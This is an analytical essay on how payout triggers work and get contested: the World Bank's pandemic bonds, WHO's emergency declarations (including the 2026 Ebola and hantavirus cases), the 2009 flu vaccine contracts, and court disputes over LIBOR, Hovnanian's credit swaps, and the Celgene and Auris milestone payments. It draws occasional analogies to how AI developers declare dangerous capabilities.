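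Donors received $1.83 in payouts for each dollar of premium. This isn't strong evidence that they made a good purchase, because the worst pandemic in a century happened to begin six and a half months before the cover expired. Ritchie and Plant compare judging the purchase by its payout to judging a lottery ticket after it has won.

A fairer test uses the odds at the time of sale. Artemis gives expected losses of 3.57% for class A and 7.74% for class B. If these are yearly figures, as is usual, and apply to the swaps as well, the expected payout was

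0.0357 × $275 million + 0.0774 × $150 million = $21.4 million a year,

or about $64 million over three years. Donors therefore paid about $1.67 for each dollar they could expect to receive. Investors in Jamaica's hurricane bonds charged higher multiples of the modeled loss, so the pandemic investors don't seem to have been especially greedy. The comparison is only as good as AIR's model, though, and pandemics have a much thinner historical record than hurricanes.

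Insurance can be a waste of money, even at a fair price, if the buyer doesn't need it. Ritchie and Plant found that the World Bank's yearly payments to countries had changed by more than $430 million in eight of the previous nine years, so the Bank could have absorbed the entire insured sum without much trouble. It could have kept the premiums and paid for outbreaks itself, on its own conditions. I find this the most convincing objection to the bonds because it would hold even if the trigger had worked perfectly.

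The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020, and closed the PEF the following April.

### Whether anyone manipulated the trigger

Before the bonds had faced an outbreak, Stein and Sridhar (2017), in *Health as a “global public good”*, worried about manipulation. They asked whether a government would still put its people first when a few more cases could bring in millions of dollars. They also pointed out that traders who bet against the bonds would profit from a large pandemic.

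Neither Meenan nor Tacheva and colleagues report that anyone falsified the data, although both discuss the scheme's faults at length. This is limited reassurance, since Madhav and colleagues were still calling for a proper independent evaluation in 2025. The incentives are more informative, because China and Iran, which supplied the deaths that met the conditions for size and spread, could not receive money from the PEF. The countries that could receive it had reported too few cases to affect a total that included China's very much.

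A false report could have been worth more for Ebola. Sixteen invented deaths in Uganda might have helped to release $90 million, yet the official count stayed at four. Ritchie and Plant think more people may have died than the authorities recorded. A government can have reasons to keep such a count low, since other countries often restrict travel and trade after an outbreak, but there is no evidence that Uganda deliberately did this.

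WHO's position was more awkward. It helped choose the thresholds, published the data that AIR used, had a nonvoting seat on the steering body and could receive some of the money. Nothing suggests that it altered any figures, and doing so unnoticed would have been hard when so many people were following the case counts. A contract that attracted less attention would be safer if different organizations held those roles.

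AIR's growth calculation was the easiest step to influence unnoticed, because so few people could repeat it. But a calculation agent that wanted to protect investors would hardly have ruled against them in its second report, which cost the bondholders alone $132.5 million. Just before that report, investors already expected to lose nearly the maximum. Class B bonds were trading slightly above 10% of face value and class A bonds were down about 15%, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

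There is much better evidence that interested parties shaped the terms. Stein and Sridhar report that a working group of the World Bank, WHO, AIR and two reinsurers, Munich Re and Swiss Re, developed most of the payout rules and risk models. Both reinsurers were potential investors, and the public had little say. The Bank itself said the thresholds reflected investors' "risk appetite" as well as the nature of the diseases.

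It is less clear that this produced the growth condition. Madhav and colleagues think the condition may have shown that an outbreak was still getting worse and that the money would still be useful when it arrived. They also suspect that it helped reassure investors who were wary of a new kind of bond. Meenan doubts that investors asked for it, since it made the bonds harder to understand and gave investors an excuse to charge more. On this view, the condition more likely came from the side buying the insurance, to make payouts rarer and premiums lower.

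Rare payouts aren't unfair if the buyer pays a lower price and knows what it is buying. *Consider inequality*, a 2020 commentary on the pandemic, objects that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance conditions. That is about one every seven years, close to the rate AIR's model implied for the two classes combined, so the donors got roughly the cover they had paid for.

The PEF's brochure promised that the insurance would pay "within days of an outbreak", but the coronavirus terms prevented any payment for at least 14 weeks.

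## Why are WHO emergency declarations called political?

The pandemic bonds paid out according to counts of cases and deaths. WHO's declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) instead depends on the judgment of one official, the Director-General. The legal definition contains no numbers, and WHO has declared some outbreaks emergencies within days and others only after most of a year. Critics often blame politics for the difference. AI developers also declare capabilities by judgment under loosely worded definitions, so WHO's much longer record is useful evidence of how this kind of trigger works.

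### The legal test and the procedure

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, define a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) as "an extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease and "potentially" requires a coordinated international response. An event has to meet all three criteria, but the word "potentially" makes the last one fairly easy to meet.

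The process usually starts with a report from the affected country. Its government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: whether the event is seriously harming public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether those countries might restrict travel or trade in response. *Global Public Health Security* points out that each answer requires some judgment. For a few diseases, including smallpox, a government must report even a single case, whatever its answers.

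WHO can also learn of an outbreak from other sources. It then asks the government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

| Step | Who acts | Room for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The affected country | It can conclude that fewer than two of the four answers are yes |
| Consultation | The Director-General and the affected country | The country can disagree, which sends the question to an Emergency Committee after 48 hours |
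| Advice | An Emergency Committee of outside experts | The Director-General picks the members, who should include an expert nominated by the affected country |
| Decision | The Director-General | The regulations list what to consider but not how much weight to give it |
| Recommendations | The Director-General | Other countries can ignore them |

The committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision under the regulations. Even Jee (2020), a Korean member of the committee on COVID-19, misunderstood this, writing in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that a declaration requires the members' consensus.

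It was also unclear whether the committee had to meet before a declaration. On May 15, 2026, Fletcher (2026) reported in *WHO to Coordinate Research on 'Natural History' of Hantavirus Transmission* that convening a committee was required before any declaration. Two days later, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an Ebola emergency without convening one.

The regulations give some support to both views. Under one paragraph, if the Director-General and the affected countries agree there is an emergency, the Director-General asks the committee about recommendations. Another lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider when deciding. Tedros relied on the first paragraph. A contract that paid on "a PHEIC declared on the advice of the Emergency Committee" would have left the parties arguing over whether the Ebola declaration counted.

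### A second, higher level

WHO's member countries added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", in amendments they adopted in June 2024. The amendments took effect for most countries on September 19, 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the changes. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

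- It has spread widely across several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and closely coordinated international action, involving the whole of government and society.

The Director-General must consider this second question whenever the answer to the first is yes. High risk is enough to meet the first three conditions, so WHO could declare a pandemic emergency before most of the damage occurs.

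The new level gives the word "pandemic" a legal definition it had lacked. When Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, WHO had no exact criteria for one, as Jee notes. But the new definition isn't measurable either, because it gives no figure for wide spread or substantial disruption. Eleven countries, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the amendments, most of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first. A contract that refers to a pandemic emergency should therefore specify that WHO's declaration is enough, even if the country concerned has not accepted the amendments.

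### The contested decisions

WHO declared eight emergencies between 2009 and 2024. Five of them, along with the Ebola declaration of 2026, drew complaints about timing or procedure.

| Outbreak | Date declared | Emergency Committee | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, West Africa | August 8, 2014 | In favor | It came more than four months after the outbreak became public |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 17, 2019 | Against three times, then in favor | It came almost a year after the outbreak became public |
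| COVID-19 | January 30, 2020 | Split, then in favor | WHO lost a week |
| Mpox | July 23, 2022 | No consensus | The Director-General went ahead without the committee's support |
| Mpox | August 14, 2024 | In favor | WHO had ended the first mpox emergency too early and followed Africa's own health agency |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 17, 2026 | Met two days later and agreed | WHO didn't treat a deadly hantavirus outbreak the same way |

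The emergency committee on Ebola first met in August 2014, when the affected countries had already reported about 1,700 cases. The following year, the Associated Press reported, based on internal emails, that senior WHO officials had resisted a declaration partly because it could anger those countries and hurt their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. No one can know how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved, but the emails are unusually direct evidence that officials considered diplomatic and economic consequences as well as the disease.

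The committee on the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo refused to recommend a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. At the June meeting, it accepted that the outbreak was extraordinary and could spread internationally, but concluded that formal recommendations from WHO wouldn't improve the response. It changed its advice in July, after the virus reached Goma, a large city on the Rwandan border.

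In June, the committee considered whether a declaration would help, although its task was to advise on whether the outbreak met the definition in the regulations. Its decision may have been good public health advice, but Opinio Juris' *COVID-19 Symposium* (2020) argues that the committee has no authority to consider anything except the legal criteria. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone whose payment depended on the declaration. An AI developer would also be considering whether a declaration would help, instead of whether the definition was met, if it declined to declare a dangerous capability because it thought its safeguards were already good enough.

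The committee on COVID-19 met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and couldn't agree. According to Opinio Juris, it held a vote, which ended in a tie, the first known to have occurred. The members reached a consensus a week later. By then, Jee writes, countries in five of WHO's six regions had confirmed cases, and the virus had spread between people outside China.

Critics accused WHO of deferring to China, which had an expert on the 15-member committee. But honest experts looking at three weeks of patchy data would also be expected to split evenly, so the tie doesn't show whether the critics were right. Several members thought it was too early for a yes-or-no choice, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When countries negotiated the 2024 amendments, they rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the PHEIC and added only a level above it.

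Director-General Tedros declared mpox an emergency in 2022, two days after the committee met, as Channels TV's *Monkeypox how a global health emergency is decided* (2022) reports. Nine members had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. *From PHEIC to PHECs* (Evaborhene, 2026) describes this as the first time a Director-General had declared a PHEIC that the committee hadn't recommended. It cites Wenham and Eccleston-Turner, who see the decision as an attempt to restore WHO's authority after COVID-19. A simpler explanation is that more than 70 countries had reported cases, and Tedros thought the minority was right.

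WHO ended that emergency in May 2023, although mpox was still spreading in Africa. On August 13, 2024, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, used its new power to declare a continental emergency. It had counted 17,541 cases and 517 deaths across 13 countries, and cases were up 160% from the same period in 2023. WHO declared a global emergency the next day.

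Evaborhene asks whether African leadership now shapes the global agenda, but admits it is unclear whether one declaration influenced the other. Tedros had announced a week earlier that he would convene a committee, so WHO was probably close to a decision anyway. Still, an insurer or fund now has to choose between two authorities that may declare at different times. A contract that accepted either declaration would pay sooner and more often than one that required both.

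### Ebola and hantavirus in May 2026

WHO learned of suspected cases in Ituri, a province in northeastern Congo, on May 5, 2026. The first samples tested negative for Ebola. Congo's national laboratory confirmed the disease on May 14, according to remarks by Tedros that WHO (2026) published the next day. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare species of Ebola virus that had no approved vaccine or treatment.

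WHO's official declaration, *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), is dated May 17, but some accounts give May 16. Tedros said he had made the declaration early on Sunday the 17th, when it was still Saturday in the Americas. A policy that expired that weekend would therefore have needed to specify a time zone.

In its declaration, WHO gave reasons for each criterion. The event was extraordinary because eight of the first 13 samples were positive, people were dying in unexplained clusters, at least four health workers had died, and the area was insecure. It threatened other countries because two travelers from Congo had tested positive in Kampala, Uganda's capital. It required coordination because no one knew how far the virus had spread.

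WHO had very little data. Ituri had eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two days earlier, Tedros had spoken of 13 confirmed cases, probably confusing the number of samples with the number of positive results. The declaration originally also listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, which WHO removed the same day after another test came back negative. None of this changed the outcome, because Tedros was relying on signs of a much larger hidden outbreak rather than the exact count.

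The Emergency Committee met on May 19 and agreed that the epidemic was a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

At the same time, WHO was dealing with a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius. Hantaviruses usually spread from rodents to people, but this one, the Andes virus, can also pass between people in close contact. On May 7, when there were eight cases and three deaths, WHO (2026) rated the public health risk as low. It did not convene a committee on the outbreak before the Ebola declaration. According to Fletcher, officials explained on May 15 that the outbreak was contained and that scientists had found no dangerous mutation.

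The hantavirus outbreak could also have met the wording of the definition. A deadly virus spreading between passengers on a ship is fairly extraordinary. More than 120 people went home or into quarantine in other countries, and WHO was working with more than 20 countries on research. WHO seems to have based its decision on how easily the virus spreads, which the definition doesn't mention.

Craig, Sheel and colleagues (2026) compare the two outbreaks in *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* Early death rates were similar, at 33% for Ebola and 27% for hantavirus, and they attribute the different decisions mainly to Ebola's ability to cause sustained epidemics. They also think politics contributed, because memories of the West African epidemic gave WHO a strong incentive to act early on Ebola. That is plausible, but these two outbreaks can't show it, because the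 medical and political reasons both favored declaring an emergency for Ebola and not for hantavirus. WHO would have made the same decisions if it had considered only one of them.

### Studies of consistency

In a 2020 study, Mullen and colleagues collected 66 statements by Emergency Committees on nine outbreaks, including flu, polio, Zika and COVID-19. For each statement, they recorded which of the three legal criteria the committee used to justify its advice and how it explained them. The committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely, applied them inconsistently and failed to explain which ones an outbreak had met. The researchers recommend standard guidelines for interpreting the criteria and a clear justification for each decision.

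This is good evidence that the committees explained their decisions badly, but weaker evidence that the decisions were bad, because a committee can apply a consistent standard and still write an unclear statement. The study also covers only outbreaks for which WHO convened a committee, so the statements wouldn't show inconsistency in which outbreaks reach a committee, such as the different treatment of Ebola and hantavirus.

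The 2026 Ebola declaration did much of what Mullen and colleagues had asked for by explaining each criterion separately. Readers can see the reasons for the decision, even if they disagree with them.

*The when is less important than the what* (Fan et al., 2023) proposes a larger change, an epidemic scale as an alternative to the PHEIC. A scale would create several boundaries to argue about instead of one, but a mistake at any one of them would matter less, and a fund could release some money at each level.

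### The case for judgment

A simple numerical threshold, the obvious remedy for inconsistency, could work very badly, as the two outbreaks of May 2026 show. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, Congo and Uganda had ten confirmed cases between them. WHO had counted ten hantavirus cases, eight of them confirmed. A rule based on confirmed cases would have treated the two outbreaks almost identically, and the pandemic bonds' minimum of 250 deaths would have excluded both.

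By November 17, six months later, Congo had 11,613 confirmed Ebola cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the disease had also reached Kenya and Nigeria. Craig and colleagues found in June that the hantavirus had shown no similar potential. Tedros and his staff had correctly told the two outbreaks apart when the counts were not enough to distinguish them.

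A more careful numerical rule, such as a threshold for suspected cases, might also have separated the two outbreaks, because Ebola had 246 suspected cases, far more than hantavirus. But a government can raise or lower that count just by changing how doctors apply the definition of a suspected case, so the count is a poor basis for a payment.

Experts can also use facts that no one thought to put in a formula, such as a lack of vaccines or fighting near the outbreak. The disadvantage is that this freedom also let the June 2019 committee consider whether a declaration would be useful. Judgment worked well in May 2026 partly because Tedros had to decide only whether the danger was serious, and the affected governments agreed with him.

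### Why countries hesitate to report

The Director-General depends heavily on information from governments, but when a government reports an outbreak, other countries may stop flights, refuse visitors or ban imports. David Heymann of Chatham House explained at the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022 that, under the old regulations of 1969, some countries did not report their infections because they wanted to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. After South African scientists reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries banned travel from southern Africa within days.

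The incentive not to report an outbreak can be strong. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its report will lead to a PHEIC, and that the resulting restrictions would cost its economy $200 million. The expected cost of reporting is $40 million. By comparison, three days after the 2026 Ebola declaration, WHO had committed $3.9 million from its emergency fund to the response. The government should still report if outside help is likely to prevent a much worse epidemic. But it might also hope that the outbreak will end on its own, in which case it would lose nothing by not reporting.

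WHO opposes restrictions so that countries lose less by reporting outbreaks. In the 2026 declaration, it urged countries not to close their borders or restrict travel and trade, since such measures "have no basis in science" and push travelers toward unmonitored crossings. But its recommendations aren't binding, so countries can still impose restrictions. In January 2020, the committee on COVID-19 asked countries that restricted traffic to send WHO their reasons within 48 hours.

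The 2024 amendments slightly reduced the benefit of staying silent. If a government refuses WHO's help with a possible emergency and the risk is serious enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries. Before the amendments, the wording was "may".

The fear of restrictions can also influence WHO, as the emails from 2014 suggest. The regulations don't make clear whether this is improper. The definition of a PHEIC doesn't mention trade, but the Director-General must consider the risk of interference with international traffic. For a government deciding whether to report, a high risk of trade restrictions is a reason to notify WHO. Officials worried about the affected country's economy have treated the same risk as a reason to delay a declaration. Both can claim to be following the regulations, which don't specify whether the risk should count for or against a declaration.

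### The flu vaccine contracts of 2009

WHO declared its first PHEIC on April 25, 2009, for a new H1N1 flu virus, as *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes. Before the outbreak, several European governments, including Britain's and Germany's, had signed "sleeping" purchase contracts that reserved a share of vaccine manufacturers' future production. A separate WHO scale divided flu pandemics into six phases, and a declaration of phase 6 activated the contracts.

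These contracts gave manufacturers a reason to maintain factories that could make pandemic vaccines, and governments knew they wouldn't have to compete for doses during a crisis. But WHO, which was not a party to the contracts, could now start large purchases by moving up one phase. It did so on June 11, 2009. The virus was milder than many governments had feared, and they were left with far more vaccine than people wanted. Germany later negotiated its order down by about a third.

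In June 2010, Cohen and Carter reported in the medical journal BMJ (*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"*) that experts who had helped write WHO's guidance on pandemic flu had done paid work for drug companies that stood to profit from that guidance. WHO hadn't publicly disclosed these ties. It had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret, so outsiders couldn't check whether they had similar ties.

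An independent committee led by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed WHO's response to the 2009 H1N1 pandemic and reported in 2011. It found no evidence of wrongdoing and no sign that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions. But it criticized how WHO handled conflicts of interest, its secrecy about the members of its Emergency Committee, and its lack of a consistent measure of the pandemic's severity.

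The findings of the two investigations can be reconciled. Cohen and Carter showed that some advisers had a financial interest and that WHO had concealed it. They didn't show that those interests caused the move to phase 6, and Fineberg's committee looked for evidence that they had and found none. Secrecy hurt WHO because it made it hard to tell whether the decision was corrupt.

The definition of phase 6 also explains the declaration without corruption. It required sustained spread in at least two countries in one WHO region and at least one country in another. By June 11, more than 70 countries had reported cases, so the virus had clearly met the condition. If anything, WHO was slow to declare a pandemic. Britain, Japan and other countries had asked it in May to consider severity first, and some governments with sleeping contracts had a financial reason to want a delay.

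The larger fault was in the contracts. Governments wanted protection against a deadly pandemic, but phase 6 depended only on how far a virus had spread. The flu met that condition, so governments had to buy vaccine even though the flu was mild. This mismatch between the trigger and the harm is called basis risk, and hurricane bonds have it too. A second condition based on the death rate would have reduced this risk, but early estimates of the death rate are often wrong, and waiting for better ones would have delayed production.

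### Funds that refer to a PHEIC today

Several newer funds refer to a PHEIC in their rules. The Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, mentions it in procedures from 2025. The First Response Fund of Gavi, an organization that buys vaccines for poorer countries, also refers to it. Some insurance policies pay out when WHO makes a declaration.

If a fund can release money only after the WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), people who need the money will put pressure on the Director-General to declare one. If a PHEIC is one of several ways to release the money, or only a reason for the fund's board to meet, they can apply to the fund instead.

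Attaching money to a declaration has the advantage that it can offset the cost of reporting. In the example above, a government faced an expected cost of $40 million. If a PHEIC also brought it $50 million in aid, the 20% chance of a declaration would be worth $10 million and the expected cost would fall to $30 million. With $200 million in aid, the government would break even. With more, it would gain from a declaration and might start to exaggerate the outbreak.

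The effect on the person who declares is harder to detect. Suppose the Director-General could reasonably decide either way on ten outbreaks, and would declare four of them emergencies if no money were involved. If the prospect of aid raises that to six, insurers will pay out 50% more often than they had expected. Each of the six declarations would be defensible, so no one could show that any particular one resulted from bias, and the Director-General might not notice the bias either.

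Money tied to a declaration can also make a Director-General less willing to declare. Member countries elect the Director-General and supply much of WHO's budget, and some of them would have to pay once a declaration released the money. A Director-General might also hold back to save a limited fund for a worse outbreak. Madhav and colleagues warn that money can make officials more or less ready to declare. Because the direction is hard to predict, an insurer can't correct for the bias simply by adding a fixed margin to its price.

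Money can also affect when an emergency ends. WHO declared polio a PHEIC in May 2014, and the declaration was still in force in early 2026, according to Evaborhene. The regulations don't allow temporary recommendations to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after a declaration, so the drafters probably didn't expect emergencies to last this long. A policy that paid each month while any PHEIC was in force would have paid for more than eleven years, a problem that a single payment at the start avoids.

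Insurance that pays on a PHEIC also carries a lot of basis risk for private buyers. If the operator of the MV Hondius had held such a policy, it would have received nothing for the hantavirus outbreak that disrupted its business, then the full amount a few days later for an Ebola epidemic thousands of miles away.

### Whether the 2026 declaration released money

WHO didn't need to declare a PHEIC to spend money from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies on the Ebola response. On May 15, two days before the declaration, Tedros announced that WHO had released $500,000 from the fund. On May 20, he told reporters that he had approved another $3.4 million (WHO, 2026).

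The declaration drew attention to the epidemic and made it easier to justify spending more, so it may still have contributed to the larger sum. But WHO also knew of almost 600 suspected cases by May 20, up from 246 four days earlier, which would have been a good reason to spend more anyway. Neither the declaration nor Tedros's remarks mentioned a payment from the Pandemic Fund, Gavi or an insurer. Funding rose after the declaration, but the public record from those days shows no payment that depended on it.

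Evaborhene takes Africa CDC's 2024 mpox declaration as proof that a continental declaration can mobilize resources quickly. He reports that the African Union disbursed $10.4 million afterward and that a partnership agreed to distribute 200,000 vaccine doses. The order of events is consistent with his claim, but a fast-growing outbreak would have attracted money and vaccines even without a formal declaration.

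The 2026 declaration did set off a different kind of commitment, the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. *Day Zero* (2026), from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which supports the mission, announced that the 100 days for the Bundibugyo virus had started with the declaration. The hundredth day was August 25. In late November, WHO's committee was still calling for faster trials of candidate vaccines and treatments, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

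Measuring development time from the declaration also makes the result depend on when WHO acts. If Tedros had waited until July, as the committee on eastern Congo did in 2019, researchers could have used the extra weeks and still reported a shorter development time. Counting from May 14, when Congo's laboratory confirmed the virus, would have avoided this problem.

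## How have parties with money at stake manipulated triggers?

The pandemic bonds and WHO's declarations gave several parties a reason to interfere, but there is little evidence that any of them did. Disputes over financial contracts have left a fuller record because the losing side often sues, and courts can make companies hand over their emails. The five disputes below involve bank lending rates, a home builder's debt, a country's economic growth, a cancer drug and a surgical robot. All five ended up in court, so they exclude contracts that worked and manipulation that nobody noticed, and they can't show how often manipulation happens.

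| Dispute | What determined the payment | What the interested party controlled | Point of attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBOR | A daily average of banks' estimates of their borrowing costs | Each bank supplied its own estimate | The measurement | Banks admitted misconduct and paid fines, but UK courts quashed eight traders' convictions |
| Hovnanian | A missed debt payment | A lender offered cheap loans in return for the missed payment | The event | Settled in 2018 before the swaps paid |
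| Argentina | Economic growth above a set rate | The government ran the statistics office and calculated the payment | The definition | Investors won in London |
| Celgene | Three drug approvals by fixed dates | The buyer prepared the applications and factories | The event (alleged) | No ruling yet on whether the buyer caused the delay |
| Auris | Regulatory clearance for surgical robots | The buyer ran the robots' development | The event | The buyer lost and owes about $811 million |

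### A missed payment made to order

A credit default swap works like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if the company has a "credit event", such as missing a debt payment. The buyer doesn't need to own any of the debt.

In late 2017, GSO Capital Partners, part of the investment firm Blackstone, held swaps on about $330 million of debt issued by Hovnanian, a New Jersey home builder. GSO offered Hovnanian new financing on unusually good terms if it would skip an interest payment of about $1 million. One of Hovnanian's subsidiaries owned the bonds, so no outside lender would lose anything. The missed payment would still count as a credit event, so the firms that had sold the swaps would have to pay GSO.

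The new financing could also make the payout larger. A swap pays the difference between the debt's face value and the auction price of the company's cheapest eligible bonds. Hovnanian agreed to issue bonds that paid 5% interest and didn't mature until 2040, terms so unattractive that the bonds would trade far below face value. If the cheapest bonds sold for 80 cents on the dollar, swaps on $330 million of debt would pay $66 million. At 50 cents, they would pay $165 million.

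Solus, a hedge fund that had sold swaps on Hovnanian, sued in January 2018, but the judge refused to block the plan. In April, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned that manufactured credit events might be illegal market manipulation. Hovnanian skipped the interest payment on May 1. At the end of the month, GSO and Solus settled, and Hovnanian made the payment within its 30-day grace period, so the swaps didn't pay out. No court decided whether the plan was legal. GSO could reasonably argue that it had followed the swaps' terms, which didn't require the company to be in financial trouble.

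The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes those terms, amended them in July 2019. Under the amendment, a missed payment doesn't count if it neither results from a decline in the company's financial condition nor causes one. That would probably have excluded Hovnanian's missed payment. The amendment made the trigger harder to manipulate but also harder to apply, because ISDA's determinations committees, which are panels of banks and investors, have to judge whether a company's finances got worse. That is more difficult than checking whether a payment arrived, which anyone can do.

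### Buyers who controlled the seller's milestones

When two companies disagree about what an unproven product is worth, the buyer often agrees to pay part of the price only if the product later reaches a milestone. The buyer then owns the product and runs the work that determines whether the buyer must make that payment.

Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene, a rival drug company, in 2019. For each Celgene share, it paid $50, one of its own shares and a "contingent value right" that would pay $9 only if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved all three of a set of Celgene drugs on time. The deadline was December 31, 2020 for liso-cel and ozanimod, and March 31, 2021 for ide-cel, according to Claims Journal's *Bristol Myers Beats $6.4 Billion Lawsuit Over Delayed Cancer Drug* (2024). If any approval was late, the agreement would end.

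Ozanimod met its deadline. The FDA approved liso-cel on February 5, 2021, 36 days late, so Bristol Myers no longer owed the holders about $6.4 billion. The FDA approved ide-cel in late March, a few days before its deadline, but the agreement had already ended. If each on-time approval had paid a third of the total, the holders would have received about $4.3 billion.

The holders allege that the delay was deliberate. Bristol Myers had promised to use "Diligent Efforts" to win the approvals. UMB Bank, the trustee suing for the holders, claims that the company left necessary information out of its first application and prepared its factories badly for inspection. GeneOnline's *Bristol-Myers Faces Lawsuit Claims Over Side-Stepping $6.4 Billion CVR Payment* reports that Bristol Myers blamed the pandemic for delaying the FDA's inspection of a Texas factory. The FDA had also found problems at two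 manufacturing sites, according to BioPharma Dive. Those problems don't show whether the delay was deliberate, since a company might fail to prepare a factory through carelessness, bad luck or a wish to miss the deadline.

No court has decided which explanation is right. Much of the litigation has been about whether UMB may sue. In December 2020, with the deadline three weeks away, a large holder complained that the original trustee had ties to Bristol Myers, and the holders replaced it with UMB. Bristol Myers accepted the change at the time, but almost two and a half years into the lawsuit it argued that the replacement was invalid because the investors had signed the papers themselves rather than through the depository that formally held their rights. A federal judge agreed and dismissed the case in September 2024.

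UMB filed a second suit that November. In December 2025 the same judge let parts of it proceed, including the breach of contract claim, according to Reuters reporter Stempel. The judge refused to reconsider in May 2026, according to court papers listed on UMB Bank's *Holders of Contingent Value Rights* page. On August 13, the Second Circuit's *UMB Bank v. Bristol-Myers* (2026) revived the first suit as well, reasoning that Bristol Myers had accepted UMB as trustee and couldn't now object. The holders can now argue their case, but they have not received any money nearly six years after the deadline.

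The Auris dispute has gone further. Auris Health was a startup with two surgical robots, Monarch and iPlatform. Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought it in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots reached ten milestones. Auris was wary because J&J was already developing a competing robot called Verb. It agreed to the deal after J&J promised to give Auris's robots the effort it usually gave a "priority medical device" and not to base decisions on whether it would owe the extra payments.

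In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson* (Will, 2024), a Delaware judge found that J&J broke its promise almost immediately. Four days after the deal closed, a J&J executive drafted a plan for "Project Manhattan", a contest in which surgeons would perform seven procedures with the iPlatform and Verb robots. The iPlatform prototype was months old, while Verb had been in development for years. Auris's engineers believed J&J would abandon the losing robot, so they stopped work on the regulatory milestones and worked on temporary fixes that would get iPlatform through the contest. iPlatform did well enough that J&J preferred it. J&J then told the team to add Verb's hardware and staff to iPlatform, which caused further delay.

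J&J argued that the contract let it use Auris's products as its wider robotics strategy required, and that iPlatform had technical problems. Will found that J&J knew the contest would set back the milestones and saw the delay as beneficial because J&J could avoid the payments, although a company that owns two competing robots has a legitimate reason to compare them. The judge also concluded that the technical problems were expected and solvable, and that J&J came up with that defense only after Auris's former shareholders had sued.

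The judge also found that J&J committed fraud over a $100 million milestone for Monarch. J&J's chief executive had described this payment as so certain that it was effectively part of the upfront price. The milestone depended on a J&J catheter, and J&J didn't tell Auris that a patient in a study of the catheter had recently died and that the FDA was investigating. J&J manipulated the bargain itself, because Auris accepted a conditional payment without knowing how likely the condition was to fail.

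The 2024 judgment awarded more than $1 billion. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), Delaware's Supreme Court upheld most of it on January 12, 2026, but reversed the part about iPlatform's first milestone. The contract required a type of FDA clearance called 510(k), which the FDA had stopped offering for that use of the robot. The trial judge had ruled that J&J should have pursued the alternative, a slower review for novel devices. The Supreme Court disagreed because the parties could have foreseen the change and had written 510(k) into the contract anyway.

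That ruling removed about $300 million from the award, according to Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*. The final judgment, entered two weeks later, was about $811 million, the winning side's law firm announced (Selendy Gay, 2026).

Neither dispute led to a new law or industry standard, but the Auris ruling binds Delaware's lower courts, and lawyers have changed their advice. *Earnout Lessons from Del. Supreme Court Decision in J&J v. Fortis Advisors* (2026) recommends that contracts specify what happens if a regulator replaces or eliminates the approval they name. An AI contract that names a benchmark would have the same problem if the benchmark's owner retired it.

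### Banks that estimated their own borrowing costs

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. It helped set the interest on trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow. The banks gave estimates rather than report actual loan rates because on many days a bank had borrowed little or nothing for the length of loan in question.

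The calculation offered some protection. With 16 banks on the panel, the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest estimates and averaged the other eight. Suppose a bank in the middle group raised its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed in that group. The average would rise by an eighth of that, or 0.005 points. On $100 billion of three-month contracts, that is worth

$100 billion × 0.00005 × 0.25 = $1.25 million.

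Extreme estimates could still move the average even though the administrator discarded them. If a bank in the middle group submitted a very high figure instead, the administrator would discard it, but another bank's fairly high figure would take its place in the average.

Traders at some banks held contracts whose value depended on LIBOR, and they asked the colleagues who submitted the estimates to raise or lower them. Some banks also submitted low estimates during the financial crisis, because a high estimate would have suggested that other banks didn't trust them. Barclays admitted both practices in June 2012 and agreed to pay US and UK authorities about £290 million. Fines for all the banks involved eventually reached about $9 billion.

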